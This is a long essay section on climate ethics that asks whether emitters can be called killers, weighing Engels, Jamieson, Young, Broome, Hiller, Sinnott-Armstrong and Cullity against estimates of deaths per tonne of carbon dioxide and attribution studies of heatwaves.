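Friedrich Engels described something like structural violence more than a century before Galtung, but he insisted on calling it murder. In *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), he wrote that when one person injures another and the victim dies, we call it manslaughter, and if the attacker knew that the injury would be fatal, we call it murder. He argued that English society also committed murder, because it put thousands of workers in conditions in which they could not live, used the law to keep them there, knew that they would die, and let the conditions continue. He considered this murder even though nobody could see the murderer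 and the deaths looked natural. He took the phrase "social murder" from the workers' newspapers. According to Wikipedia's *Social murder*, by "society" he meant the class that held social and political control.

The charge depends on knowledge, so Engels promised to prove it from official documents and Parliament's own reports. He also compared death rates. About one person in 45 died each year in England and Wales as a whole, but nearly one in 33 died in Manchester and its neighbouring towns. Researchers who estimate climate deaths also compare the actual toll with the toll under better conditions.

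Malm's argument against the oil companies also relies on what the killers know rather than what they want. His "paupericide" is closer to social murder than to genocide. *Mainstream News Media's Engagement with Friedrich Engels's Concept of Social Murder* describes the return of the phrase "social murder" in academic writing about health inequality, and reports a significant rise since 2017 in news coverage that evokes the idea.

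Engels's argument has two weak points. The first is that a class doesn't know things the way a person does. A parliamentary report on fever shows that the people who wrote it, and perhaps the members who read it, knew about the fever, but not that a mill owner who never opened it did. Criminal law handles this problem for companies by asking what the senior managers knew, but a class has no senior managers. The second is that Engels conceded the offence was "more one of omission than of commission", which weakens his charge for anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die. He has a partial answer, since people who use the law to hold others in a deadly place are doing more than letting them die. The nearest climate parallel is a state that turns back people whose land can no longer feed them.

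By Engels's test, people who burned coal in 1845 were not committing social murder through the climate. He complained about carbon dioxide, which he called carbonic acid gas, but only because he thought it collected in London's streets and left people tired and weak.

### Jack, Jill and the bicycle

The philosopher Dale Jamieson has tried to show that climate change has few of the features of ordinary wrongdoing. Kingston's *Climate Change as a three part ethical problem* quotes in full a series of six cases that Jamieson published in 2010.

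| Case | What Jack does | What the ordinary theft had and this case lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He steals Jill's bicycle | Nothing |
| 2 | He and a group of strangers, each acting alone, take one part each until the bicycle has disappeared | A single thief |
| 3 | He takes one part from each of a large number of bicycles, including Jill's | A victim with a serious loss |
| 4 | He orders a used bicycle from a shop, and a chain of events ends with Jill losing hers on another continent | Nearness, and any plan to rob her |
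| 5 | Centuries before Jill, he uses up the materials for making bicycles, so she can never have one | A victim alive at the same time |
| 6 | He and many people he has never met, each acting alone, set off a chain of events that leaves many future people in another part of the world without bicycles | All of these |

Cases 2 to 5 each change the ordinary theft in case 1 in a different way, and case 6 combines all the changes. Jamieson thinks we become less sure that morality is involved as we move away from case 1, and that in case 6 some people may not feel it is involved at all. He thinks case 6 is the most like climate change.

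There is still a harm, and there are still people whose acts led to it. But Jack never singled Jill out, never met her, took nothing directly from her and made only a small contribution to the harm. Jamieson concludes that we would have to revise our everyday idea of moral responsibility before we could apply it to climate change. He proposes that a duty to respect nature better explains why climate change is urgent.

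Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher of climate change, replies that the sixth case omits most of what makes climate change bad. Never owning a bicycle is a minor loss. Jamieson doesn't say why Jack acts as he does, whereas many rich people's emissions come from luxuries. Climate change already harms people near the emitters as well as people far away. The emitters are hardly strangers acting independently, since they include the citizens of rich countries that keep promising to emit less.

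In Gardiner's own case, George and his friends like big firework displays, and the burning debris mostly falls on the poorer neighbourhoods across the river. They know that houses may catch fire, but they keep making the displays bigger while saying that they will cut back. Almost everyone blames George. Kingston thinks this case goes too far the other way, because fireworks are an optional amusement and emissions are a by-product of nearly everything people make. Many victims of climate change also emit a good deal themselves, and George's debris lands the same night, whereas the harm from emissions comes much later.

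If we replace the bicycles in Jamieson's sixth case with lives, many people who have never met cause the deaths of many people elsewhere. That sounds far worse than a shortage of bicycles, but it is no easier to say what Jack in particular did wrong. So the series supports only the conclusion that blame is hard to divide among very many people. It gives no reason to think the harm matters less.

Kingston argues that none of the complicating features of climate harm would excuse anyone on its own. Booby-trapping a time capsule is wrong even if nobody opens it for centuries, and murdering two people if a coin lands tails is about as bad as murdering one. If the features excuse anybody, they do so only in combination. Kingston suggests separating three questions that Jamieson treats as one: how much everyone must do between them, how to divide the work, and what each of us should do when others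 won't do their share. A person can be sure of the answer to the first and unsure about the other two.

### Spills, floods and the everyday causes

Courts prefer cases like Jamieson's first one. The BP prosecution was about one oil rig, the PG&E prosecution was about one fire, and the case before the judge in Valencia is about one late alert.

In *Ecocide and the Colonization of the Future*, Gabriëls and Nauta call this habit the "blinding fallacy". Outrage at an oil spill or a forest fire can blind people as oncoming headlights blind a driver. People see an occasional event caused by somebody's grave error and overlook the causes that are always there. Gabriëls and Nauta think the chief cause is an economic system that lets companies pass their costs on to outsiders. Their classic example is a company that pollutes a river and leaves taxpayers to pay for the water treatment plant. They also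 object to blaming China and India for the emissions of factories that make goods for customers in richer countries.

They are right that a spill gets more attention than the oil that reaches customers safely. But an incident can also help expose the structure behind it. Misti Leon's lawsuit over a single death may force some of the world's largest oil companies to hand over decades of records. A jury can follow a case about a daughter and her mother more easily than a case against the world economy.

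It also isn't clear that Gabriëls and Nauta are right to name the neoliberal form of capitalism as the structure responsible. A 2014 study by Richard Heede traced 63 percent of carbon and methane emissions since 1854 to 90 producers, 40 of which were mainly state-owned or run directly by governments. Gabriëls and Nauta could reply that state companies sell to the same world market as private ones. But the Soviet Union burned enormous amounts of coal without much of a market, and most kinds of government seem to be drawn to cheap energy.

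### Who has to act

In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people can be responsible for changing a harmful system even if they are not at fault. She distinguished this forward-looking responsibility from liability, which assigns fault for past harm. People who buy clothes sewn in sweatshops have usually broken no rule and wished nobody ill. But she argued that they take part in the process that keeps the sweatshops open, so they share a responsibility to join with others and change it. Their responsibility is greater if they have more power over the process, gain more from it, have more of an interest in changing it, or already belong to a group that could act together.

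Jamieson (2015), in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, develops a similar idea, which he calls intervention-responsibility and describes as close in spirit to Young's. An agent has this responsibility for an undesirable state of affairs if the agent could do a lot to reduce it without excessive burden. Nobody has to show who caused what. Jamieson says openly that he is shaping the concept for a purpose. He compares climate activists to the abolitionists, one of whom told British shoppers in 1791 that every pound of slave-grown sugar contained two ounces of human flesh. The abolitionists were trying to establish a new view of who was responsible for slavery.

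The usual objection to the structural view is that it excuses people who had choices. Competition partly explains why Exxon kept selling oil, since a company that stopped would have lost its customers to a rival. It is a much weaker explanation of why Exxon played down climate risk when addressing its shareholders in 1990, because the company could have admitted what it knew and kept selling.

Defenders of the structural view can reply that if every oil executive had resigned in 1990, their successors would have done much the same, and just as many people would have died. That is probably true, but it doesn't clear the executives who stayed, any more than having a colleague ready to take his place clears Franz, the SS officer who tortured a prisoner to death.

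Martha Nussbaum made a related objection to Young in the foreword to Young's book. She argued that people who have a responsibility to act and don't do so in time are at fault. Otherwise they could neglect a forward-looking responsibility forever without deserving blame. This seems right, and it brings back the backward-looking questions that Young wanted to put aside. Jamieson's essay ends up in much the same place. He defines responsibility without mentioning fault, but then says that most of the big fossil fuel producers *violate* theirs most of the time, which sounds a lot like blame.

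The better structural writers don't deny that people make choices. Galtung warned that attending only to structural violence would be as bad a fallacy as attending only to personal violence. Gabriëls and Nauta define ecocide as the destruction of ecosystems by "human agency and socio-economic structures", and say they mention both deliberately. Understood this way, the structural view is mainly about what would have to change for the deaths to stop. It doesn't rule out manslaughter charges against people who hid what they knew.

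### How many people, and how much life

To a utilitarian, the dead lose the same thing whoever is to blame. Suppose heat kills one man because of a power company's emissions, and his neighbour dies in the same heat because the city opened no cool room. Each would otherwise have lived another six years. A utilitarian would consider the two deaths equally bad and think it a mistake to spend more on preventing the first kind than the second just because someone "killed" the first man.

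Broome develops this approach in *Utilitarianism and Climate Change* by counting years of life lost as well as deaths, because a death is worse the more life it takes away. If 100 people in their eighties each lose five years, the total is 500 years, compared with 6,000 if 100 small children each lose sixty. A murder charge would be the same in both cases. Broome also criticises economists who put a lower value on deaths in poor countries because people there would pay less to reduce their risk of dying. He says poor people offer less money because they need it more, and their lives are not worth any less.

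In his earlier essay on climate change and death, Broome argued that we can't avoid weighing lives against electricity or holidays, though some readers will resist doing so. If lives had infinite value, a health service would do no hip replacements, since a new hip ends great pain but doesn't make anyone live longer. He also argued that saving a life just gives a person more of the ordinary goods that make a life pleasant, such as time with friends, good food, or travel, so we can weigh a longer life against a more pleasant one.

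That is convincing for a choice within a single life. A patient who risks surgery faces the danger and gets the benefit. With fossil fuels, one person gets the heating or the holiday and another dies, and those who care about the word "killing" usually care about this difference. Broome writes that the principle that we should not harm others is a widely recognised reason to cut our emissions, but "it is not a utilitarian reason". He is setting out what utilitarianism implies, and doesn't argue in the essay that the principle is false.

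Broome estimates that $10 spent on cutting emissions, at the price of a reliable offset at the time, saves about four hours of life, while $10 given to a good malaria charity saves more than 500 hours. So a utilitarian with a little money to spare should give it to the charity, and has to cut her own emissions only to the extent that doing so costs her almost nothing or helps persuade her government to act.

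Governments are in a different position because they have much more to spend. Broome says a government, too, should spend its first $10 on malaria. But a few hundred billion dollars would be enough to eradicate malaria, and after that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Addressing climate change would take tens of trillions. He therefore thinks governments should spend very large sums on cutting emissions, and he reaches this conclusion without calling anyone a killer.

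Counting deaths also gives the same result for a murderer and an emitter who cause equally many, which most people find hard to accept. Utilitarians usually answer that they can still judge the two differently. If the murderer's victims survive, he will try again, whereas the emitter will be relieved, so there is reason to fear the murderer more and punish him more heavily. On this account, "murder" is a useful word for a dangerous kind of person. Calling climate deaths murder would also be useful if it led people to burn less coal, but a mistake if it made them stop listening.

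### Hiller and the stranded friend

Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" is probably the best-known argument for counting distant deaths. If you pass a child drowning in a pond, you should pull the child out even if it ruins your clothes. Singer saw no moral difference between that child and a refugee on another continent whom your money could save. Avram Hiller, in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, adapts the argument to a pleasure drive in a car that burns a lot of petrol:

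1. It is bad if someone's afternoon is ruined.
2. If you can prevent or avoid something bad without giving up anything morally significant, you ought to.
3. Skipping a Sunday drive avoids harm equivalent to one ruined afternoon.
4. Skipping a Sunday drive is not a morally significant loss.
5. So you ought not to go for the drive.

Hiller illustrates this by imagining that you invite a friend for a drive and leave her stranded somewhere unpleasant for six hours while you enjoy the road. Few people would defend that. Because the driver helps cause this harm, Singer's critics can't use one of their standard replies, that we have no strong duty to relieve suffering we didn't cause.

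The third step depends on John Nolt's estimate that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people. From this, Hiller calculates that a 25-mile drive causes somebody about six hours of harm. By Broome's figure, the same drive would shorten lives by a little over three minutes in total. The figures measure somewhat different things, since Nolt includes suffering as well as death, but the gap is large enough to matter, because few people would cancel an outing that would shorten a stranger's life by three minutes.

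Deontologists often reject utilitarianism because it asks too much. Yet Hiller thinks most of them should accept that we must not do harm we can easily avoid, and in an economy that runs on carbon, nearly everything we do causes a little harm of that kind. A utilitarian may go for a drive if she enjoys it more than it hurts others, but a deontologist can't excuse a harm by pointing to his own pleasure, so he has to give up the drive and many other things. Hiller compares our world to one in which every act, however pleasant, tortures somebody slightly. In such a world, deontology would probably be more demanding than utilitarianism.

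Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hardly need to change their lives. Singer had already told them to give away most of what they could spare. Hiller uses Singer's estimate at the time of $200 to $2,000 to save a life. Even at $2,000, someone who fails to give $4,000 allows as much harm as an American causes by a lifetime of emissions, and $4,000 is far easier to give up than a lifetime of driving, heating and flying. Broome's more recent figure of up to $5,000 a life raises the sum to $10,000 but doesn't change the conclusion.

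So climate change should most disrupt the lives of the people who take the word "killing" most seriously. The word may also explain some of the passion about the subject. Hiller suspects that we worry about our flights and forget about malaria because harm we do is more vivid to us than harm we could prevent.

Deontologists have some replies. They already accept small risks to others in exchange for ordinary benefits, since they let people drive although any drive might kill a pedestrian. Hiller puts the chance that the drive's emissions ruin a life at about one in 100,000, which he thinks is too high to ignore. Broome's estimate of the chance of killing somebody with thirty years left to live is closer to one in five million, which a moderate deontologist could reasonably accept. A deontologist may also be able to pay for cuts elsewhere that cancel his emissions. But these replies help the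 driver much more than they help a company whose emissions will probably kill 100 people.

Hiller is cautious about the conclusion for consequentialists too. One person's $10,000 may do the most good against malaria, while $10 trillion might do more good against climate change. He leaves out most harm to animals and ecosystems, and isn't sure how to count a small chance of global catastrophe. He also doesn't say that people may emit as much as they like, since they can usually both give to charity and emit less.

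### The coal plant

Followers of Galtung or Young would ask why the coal plant was such a good investment and why the 100 people had no protection from the heat. Perhaps the government subsidised coal, the bank lent cheaply, and nobody had to pay for the damage. If the owners had refused to build, the same subsidies would have attracted somebody else. The answers would be useful, especially to a government that wants to prevent the next plant.

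How far the structure excuses the owners depends on how much choice they had. If their bank would have ruined them for refusing and the region had no other source of power, the structure explains most of what happened. If they could have built a wind farm at a similar price, it explains very little. On Jamieson's account of responsibility, they are among the people who could most easily have reduced the harm. They are also not much like Jack in his sixth case, because they voted together in one room with the forecast in front of them.

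A utilitarian would want to know the victims' ages, how much good the electricity would do, and what else could supply it. If the plant will power clinics that save 200 people of about the same age as the victims, and nothing else could power them, the owners ought to open it. If a wind farm would save the same 200, they ought to build that instead. Whether the owners hope their elderly pensioners will die doesn't change this calculation, though such a hope would be a good reason not to let them manage pensions.

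The two ways of thinking differ most if the owners open the plant for profit and then give $500,000 to a malaria charity. At $5,000 a life, the gift would save about 100 people. A utilitarian would say the owners should have built the wind farm and given the money as well, but that the plant and the gift together are no worse than doing neither, and perhaps better if the malaria patients are young. Most people would say the owners had killed 100 people and saved 100 others, and that the families of the first 100 were still entitled to an explanation.

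## Whether a death can be traced to an emitter

Nobody is a killer unless someone died because of what they did. The coal plant's owners may have foreseen deaths and hidden the forecast, but if their carbon dioxide never kills anyone, neither "murder" nor "manslaughter" applies. Courts have their own tests for causation, but before they can apply them, someone has to work out how much difference one emitter's carbon dioxide makes to who dies. Philosophers have mostly argued about the emissions of a single driver, while scientists have recently made more progress on those of large companies.

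### A Sunday drive

"It's Not My Fault", a 2005 article by the American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, is about the kind of Sunday pleasure drive that Hiller later condemned. He concluded that the driver has no moral obligation to stay at home, because warming happens on such a scale that it would be just as bad without the drive. He compared the driver to someone who doesn't cause a flood by pouring a quart of water into a river that is already about to overflow after torrential rain.

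Sinnott-Armstrong didn't think it is always innocent to join in a harm that would happen anyway. Suppose it takes three people to push a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and five are already pushing. On his view, someone who joins them is a cause of the death, because he means to hurt the passenger and because what he does is unusual. Driving for fun is neither malicious nor unusual. Because intent helps determine what counts as a cause on this view, it is awkward for anyone who hopes to settle who caused a death before asking about intent.

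Sinnott-Armstrong also conceded that it is morally better not to waste petrol, and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps feel guilty, according to *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong*, a university outline of the article. His main argument still persuades others. Despite its title, Vance's *Against Sinnott-Armstrong* (2025) calls the idea that our emissions are a drop in the bucket compelling.

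John Broome calls the view that one person's emissions do no harm "individual denialism", and he thinks it rests on two mistakes. Bakshi (2023) reconstructs his argument in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* before attacking it. The first mistake concerns the weather. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny change today can lead to a completely different state later. Broome expects the world's weather in a few decades to be entirely different if you go for a drive than if you don't. Typhoons will form at other times and places, and cholera will break out among other people, so some people will die who would have lived and others will live who would have died. He puts the chance that the drive does neither good nor harm at "literally zero".

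The second mistake concerns risk. Nobody can know what the drive will do, so Broome says we should judge it by its expected harm. The expected harm is greater than zero, because more carbon dioxide warms the world and a warmer world is more dangerous on average.

This is a good answer to the claim that the drive does nothing, but a strange reason to call the driver a killer. If Broome is right, she has probably caused some strangers' deaths and prevented others, and so has her neighbour who stayed at home. Bakshi objects that whatever you do instead of driving also changes the atmosphere, so by Broome's reasoning you do expected harm either way. That goes too far, because expected harm depends on comparing the two choices, and staying at home is the safer one. But the objection does work against anyone who uses chaotic weather to argue that the driver killed a particular person.

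Bakshi also argues that Broome would have to condemn breathing, since every breath puts carbon dioxide into the air. The usual reply is that plants recently took that carbon out of the air, so breathing adds almost nothing to the total. Bakshi says Broome can't use this reply because Broome cares only about expected harm. But the expected harm comes from adding to that total, so it seems Broome can use the reply.

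### Smooth, stepped or chaotic

In *Climate harms*, Cullity (2019) asks what shape the line would have on a graph of harm against the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

Cullity rules out a smooth relation between emissions and harm, in which each extra molecule adds a tiny bit of warming and each bit of warming adds a tiny bit of harm, too small for anyone to feel. That picture makes individual denialism tempting, but deaths come one at a time, and a warmer world has extra storms and epidemics, not just slightly stronger versions of the same ones.

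Harm could also rise with emissions in steps. Most emissions would then hurt nobody, but occasionally one would set off an extra storm or epidemic. Nobody could ever locate the steps, but there must be some if warming does any harm at all. Sinnott-Armstrong would then usually be right that the drive harms nobody. But Cullity compares the driver to someone who dumps toxic waste near a town, knowing that it will probably never reach the water supply. In both cases, the fact that harm is unlikely is a poor excuse for taking the risk.

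In the third possibility, Broome's, the line jumps up, down or sideways with every emission, most often up. Cullity reports that scientists can't yet tell whether the staircase or Broome's chaotic line is right. Some experts think that small disturbances don't normally grow into storms but sometimes can. If so, Broome's "literally zero" is too confident.

Cullity thinks the choice between the staircase and chaotic weather doesn't matter morally because the expected harm is the same either way. That's right if we only want to know whether the drive is too risky, and expected harm can also support an accusation that the driver endangered people. But the choice does matter if we want to call the driver a killer, because that accusation requires an actual death. On the staircase, a few unlucky drivers add to the death toll and the rest don't, and nobody will ever find out which ones did. If the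 weather is chaotic, every driver causes some deaths and prevents others.

Defenders of the drive also reply to the staircase that billions of people are emitting all the time, so if my emission hadn't crossed the threshold, somebody else's would have a moment later. Cullity answers by looking at peak temperature. Warming that peaks at 5°C will do more harm than warming that peaks at 2°C. If the peak rises from 2°C by a billionth of a degree at a time, nearly every step may harm no one extra, but if that were true of every step, 5°C would be no worse than 2°C. So some tiny additions make a difference, and mine could be one of them.

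Cullity adds that making a difference isn't the same as causing. Franz, the SS officer with a colleague ready to take his place, caused a death without making a difference to whether it happened. The reverse is also possible. In Cullity's example, someone throws a brick at a window while a bystander who could have blocked it stays put. The bystander made a difference to whether the window broke, but the thrower caused it to break. Cullity's argument shows only that some emissions make a difference.

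### A quarter of a death

Cullity then estimates the expected harm of one person's lifetime emissions. He multiplies the total harm that the world's emissions during that lifetime will ever do (H) by that person's share of those emissions (P):

E = H × P

P, one person's share of world emissions, is easier to work out than H. People in the highest-emitting countries each emit 16 to 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the world emits 36 billion, so P is about one two-billionth. He works out H as follows.

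1. The World Health Organization put climate deaths at 150,000 for the year 2000. The Global Humanitarian Forum, using the same models, put them at 300,000 for 2010.
2. Cullity supposes that he lives another 35 years and that carbon dioxide in the air then stops rising, which leads to about 1.8°C of warming.
3. If deaths keep rising with temperature at the rate of 2000 to 2010, they reach 540,000 a year.
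4. The warming lasts for 1,000 years, which makes 540 million deaths.

One two-billionth of 540 million deaths is about a quarter of a death. By the same method, the emissions cause about 290 "serious effects", in which someone needs emergency help or loses much of their livelihood.

Most of this result comes from assuming that people go on dying at the same rate for a thousand years. Over only a century, the answer would be about one fortieth of a death. Cullity refuses to shorten the period, even though future people may learn to take carbon dioxide out of the air, because, he argues, someone who creates a threat can't defend himself by pointing out that others may avert it. This is fair as a point about blame, but it makes the figure a poor forecast. Laying a landmine is wicked even if a clearance team will probably find it, but that mine is less likely to kill anyone than one in a place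 where nobody is looking.

A thousand years of warmth also need not cause a thousand years of deaths. Broome points out that people live everywhere from the tropics to the Arctic, and death rates rise when temperatures depart from the local average. He therefore assumes that once warming stops, people will gradually adapt and the new temperature will stop killing them. That may be too hopeful for places where the heat comes close to what a body can survive, or where the sea keeps rising, but his argument still casts serious doubt on the multiplication by 1,000.

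Two smaller assumptions affect the estimate in opposite directions. Cullity says that the world warmed by about half a degree between 2000 and 2010, but the usual figure is about 0.2°C a decade. If deaths doubled over 0.2°C of warming, each degree would be much deadlier, and the same method would give 900,000 deaths a year and nearly half a death per person. But his total also includes deaths from carbon dioxide emitted before he was born, which should not count towards H.

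Cullity considers the result a lower limit, because the health estimates leave out many kinds of harm and the second degree of warming is likely to do more damage than the first. But he doesn't think it proves that the emitter did wrong, since it ignores how responsible the emitter is for the harm. Loud noise makes aggressive people more violent, so a noisy neighbour may contribute to an assault, but most of the blame belongs to the attacker. Emissions likewise do harm partly because governments that could have acted often didn't, and because poverty leaves some people far more exposed than others. He blames well-off people mainly for not joining the many who already pay to offset their emissions.

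### Tonnes per death

Other writers have reached similar figures by very different methods. The best known among philosophers is Nolt's estimate, which Hiller used, of one or two victims per American lifetime, counted over the next thousand years. Cullity objects that Nolt assumes, without argument, that the emissions of people now living will kill or seriously harm 4% of the world's population.

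The economist Daniel Bressler gives the most careful figure in *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021). He started with DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and added an estimate of how death rates change with temperature, based on a systematic review of earlier studies. His central estimate is that every 4,434 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one additional death between 2020 and 2100. At that rate, the 1,276 tonnes an average American emits in a lifetime would cause 0.29 deaths, and an average Indian's lifetime emissions would cause 0.03.

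In *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (2019), Richard Parncutt, a musicologist at the University of Graz in Austria, starts from the fact that burning about a trillion tonnes of carbon would warm the planet by 2°C. He guesses that this would cause about a billion early deaths over one to two centuries. Dividing the carbon by the deaths gives his 1,000-tonne rule, one future death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon.

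Parncutt's rule uses tonnes of carbon, whereas the other estimates use tonnes of carbon dioxide. Carbon makes up 12 of the 44 units of mass in a carbon dioxide molecule, so burning 1,000 tonnes of carbon produces about 3,670 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Applying his rule to tonnes of carbon dioxide without converting them multiplies each emitter's estimated deaths by almost four. The average American would then appear to cause more than one death instead of about a third of one.

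| Estimate | Carbon dioxide per death | Which deaths | Warming and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolt | None given; one or two people per American lifetime | Serious suffering as well as death | The next 1,000 years |
| Cullity | About 5,000 tonnes, if someone emits 16–17 tonnes a year for 80 years | Mostly hunger and disease, with some weather disasters | 1.8°C for 1,000 years |
| Bressler, weak climate policy | 4,434 tonnes | Temperature only | 4.1°C by 2100 |
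| Bressler, strong climate policy | 9,318 tonnes | Temperature only | 2.4°C by 2100 |
| Parncutt | About 3,670 tonnes (range 1,100 to 11,000) | All causes, including hunger and war | 2°C, over one to two centuries |

Three of the figures fall between roughly 3,500 and 5,000 tonnes, but their agreement is largely a coincidence. Bressler leaves out famine, floods and disease and stops at 2100, while Cullity includes them and continues for a millennium. If both had used the same period, whether 80 years or a millennium, their figures would be far apart.

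Broome counts lost time instead of deaths. His later estimate is that a tonne of carbon dioxide shortens people's lives by about four hours in total, so a typical European's 560 tonnes take away about three months. He had earlier estimated that an average American takes away six or seven years of life if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and about half a year if it responds moderately strongly (Broome 2024, *Writings on Climate Change*, a list of his papers with summaries). At four hours a tonne, the 4,434 tonnes behind one of Bressler's deaths would take away only about two years of life. Either most of the people who die in Bressler's model are old or ill, or the two men assume quite different amounts of warming, or both.

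### One billion deaths

Parncutt's guess became famous in 2023, when Roger Hallam, a founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC that if warming reached 2°C, mainly richer people would kill about a billion mainly poorer people. He was relying on a paper Parncutt had written with Joshua Pearce, an engineer. Mark Lynas, a British writer who campaigns for climate action, replied that a calculation is only as good as its inputs, and that accurate science would help activists more, including in court.

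Pearce and Parncutt (2023), in *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, defend the figure of a billion deaths partly by noting that it is only 10% of a future population of ten billion, all of whom will need food and water. This shows that the figure is conceivable, but not that it is likely. They calculate that it means about 10 million deaths a year for a century. They put the current toll at roughly one million a year, so it would have to rise tenfold and stay there.

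The evidence in Parncutt's original paper is weaker than its arithmetic suggests. He cites a remark by the journalist George Monbiot that inaction would condemn hundreds of millions of people to death. He also cites Nolt's estimate of one or two victims per American, and reasons from it that a billion rich people are ending the lives of a billion poor ones. His figure of a billion therefore depends on Nolt's 4%, which nobody had argued for, and it counts everyone Nolt described as suffering as if they had died.

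Parncutt calls his estimate unreliable and gives a range from 300 million to 3 billion. He thinks studies like Bressler's miss the main danger, which is hunger and disease among people who are already poor, along with wars over water and the collapse of ecosystems. He may be right that the biggest risks are the hardest to model. But the studies that start from data give far lower estimates. In Bressler's model, 83 million people die by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C, and 9 million if warming stops at 2.4°C. The Climate Impact Lab, a group of American economists and climate scientists, expects about 40 million deaths by the end of the century on a path to roughly 2°C.

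Critics also object to these lower figures, partly because the most alarming of them assume much higher emissions than is likely. London Review of Books' *Ten Million a Year* (2021) reports that the Climate Impact Lab's highest estimate was 73 deaths a year per 100,000 people by 2100, in a scenario with implausibly high emissions. A more plausible scenario gave fewer than 20. In a world of ten billion people, those rates would mean 7.3 million and less than 2 million deaths a year. Bressler's figure of 4,434 tonnes per death also comes from a very hot scenario, and the toll per tonne is about half as large in the cooler one.

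Each extra bit of warming does more damage than the last. Bressler calculates that a million tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 will kill about five people between 2046 and 2050, when warming in his hot scenario is 2°C, and 40 between 2096 and 2100, when it is 4°C. The number of people killed by a tonne emitted today therefore depends mostly on how much everybody else emits later.

Another objection is that storms, floods and droughts kill far fewer people than they did a century ago, even though the planet has warmed. Better forecasts, stronger buildings and food aid have saved many lives and will presumably save more, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who projects future deaths by simply extending a line upwards. But the fall in deaths doesn't show that warming kills nobody. To show that, we would have to compare today's deaths with those in a cooler world that had the same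 forecasts and food aid. Weather disasters also cause only a small share of climate deaths. In the figures Cullity uses, 90% come from gradual environmental damage, which leads to hunger and disease.

Cold complicates the estimates most, because milder winters save lives, and in the most optimistic studies they save more than hotter summers take. Bressler's low estimate is negative, meaning that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide would prevent deaths, and his high estimate is three times his central one. Warming also kills in ways other than heat, so a negative total for all causes seems unlikely. But Bressler's range is too wide to support an exact count of the people an oil company has killed.

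### Companies and heatwaves

To trace harm to a company, scientists have to find out how much the company warmed the planet and what that warming did. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues did both for 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025). They started with 226 heatwaves from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and dropped 13 that their method couldn't handle. For each of the 213, they used temperature records and climate models to estimate how likely and how hot the same event would have been in the climate of 1850 to 1900.

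Warming made every one of these heatwaves hotter and more likely. A typical heatwave of the 2000s was about 20 times as likely as it would have been without warming, and one of the 2010s about 200 times. The largest effect was on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat dome, in which Juliana Leon died. Warming made it about 3.1°C hotter in the United States.

The researchers then examined the "carbon majors", the 180 largest producers of fossil fuels and cement, including states such as the former Soviet Union. They used company records going back to 1854 and counted emissions from customers' cars and boilers as well as from the producers' own operations. They ran a climate model with all historical emissions, then again without each producer's, and attributed the difference in warming to that producer. The world had warmed by 1.30°C in 2023, of which the 180 producers together account for 0.67°C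 and the largest 14 for 0.33°C.

The most quoted result is that each producer's emissions alone were enough to make between 16 and 53 of the heatwaves possible. The Soviet Union has the highest count, and Elgaugol, the smallest company on the list, has the lowest. A heatwave is classed as "virtually impossible" without warming if warming made it at least 10,000 times likelier, so a heatwave that one producer made "possible" could still have been very unlikely. For example, if a heatwave had one chance in a billion in the climate before warming, Elgaugol's emissions could raise that to one in 100,000. The heatwave actually happened in a world that many other emitters had also warmed, so the result doesn't quite show that Elgaugol alone was responsible for 16 heatwaves.

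No producer added more than 0.18°C to any heatwave in the study, and the largest 14 typically added between 0.01°C and 0.09°C each. If one oil company had never existed, the Pacific Northwest could still have had its heat dome, only a fraction of a degree cooler. Nobody can say whether that difference would have saved Juliana Leon. The study also counts heatwaves, not deaths, and its database includes only nine heatwaves from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, where people have surely died in many more.

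*Centuries of global heating from Carbon Majors* (Henrie 2026) simulates the warming that 178 producers' past emissions will cause up to 2500. The warming persists in every scenario, which supports the part of Cullity's calculation about how long warming lasts. The same past emissions cause more warming if the world cuts its emissions than if it doesn't, because each tonne of carbon dioxide traps more heat when there is less of it in the air. That doesn't make them deadlier, since an extra tenth of a degree should kill fewer people in a cool world than in a hot one.

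In July 2026 campaigners announced in *New Landmark National Academies Report Affirms the Science Behind Holding Polluters Accountable* (Common Dreams, 2026) that the US National Academies had endorsed this kind of evidence. The headline is the campaigners' own reading, and climate models cannot establish legal or moral accountability. In October, Kurmelovs's *A Team of Australian Researchers Wants to Bring Attribution Science to the Masses* (2026) described a free tool that should make it easier for anyone to link a particular company to a particular harm.

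### Single projects

The usual way to estimate deaths from one oilfield or power station is to multiply its emissions by an estimate of deaths per tonne. *Estimating the deadly consequences of Equinor's fossil fuel product use* (Joshi 2026), a campaign briefing, does this for Norway's state oil company. Equinor's customers emitted 257.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025 by burning what it sold. The briefing multiplies this by 138 deaths per million tonnes, a Greenpeace figure that builds on Bressler's work, and by Bressler's own figure of 225, to get 34,000 to 58,000 deaths. It also cites a preprint with figures between 448 and 1,089, which would give 115,000 to 281,000 deaths. The highest estimate is about eight times the lowest, so the briefing supports "probably tens of thousands" better than any particular number.

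Joshi also writes that Equinor's emissions alone could have caused nearly a quarter of the 213 heatwaves. Quilcaille and colleagues make the weaker claim that the emissions would have made those heatwaves possible.

In Greenpeace's court case against the Norwegian state over three oilfields, an expert calculated that the fields' emissions would expose 2,708,271 children born between 2010 and 2020 to one extra heatwave each. The number is absurdly precise, but the reasoning is sound, because a very small amount of warming spread over a very large number of people will push some of them over a limit. The calculation did not estimate how many of these children would die.

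This kind of multiplication doesn't show whether the emissions were justified. *The global temperature-related mortality impact of earlier decarbonization* applies Bressler's model to the emissions of Australia's hospitals and clinics, and nobody would call the country's nurses killers because of the result.

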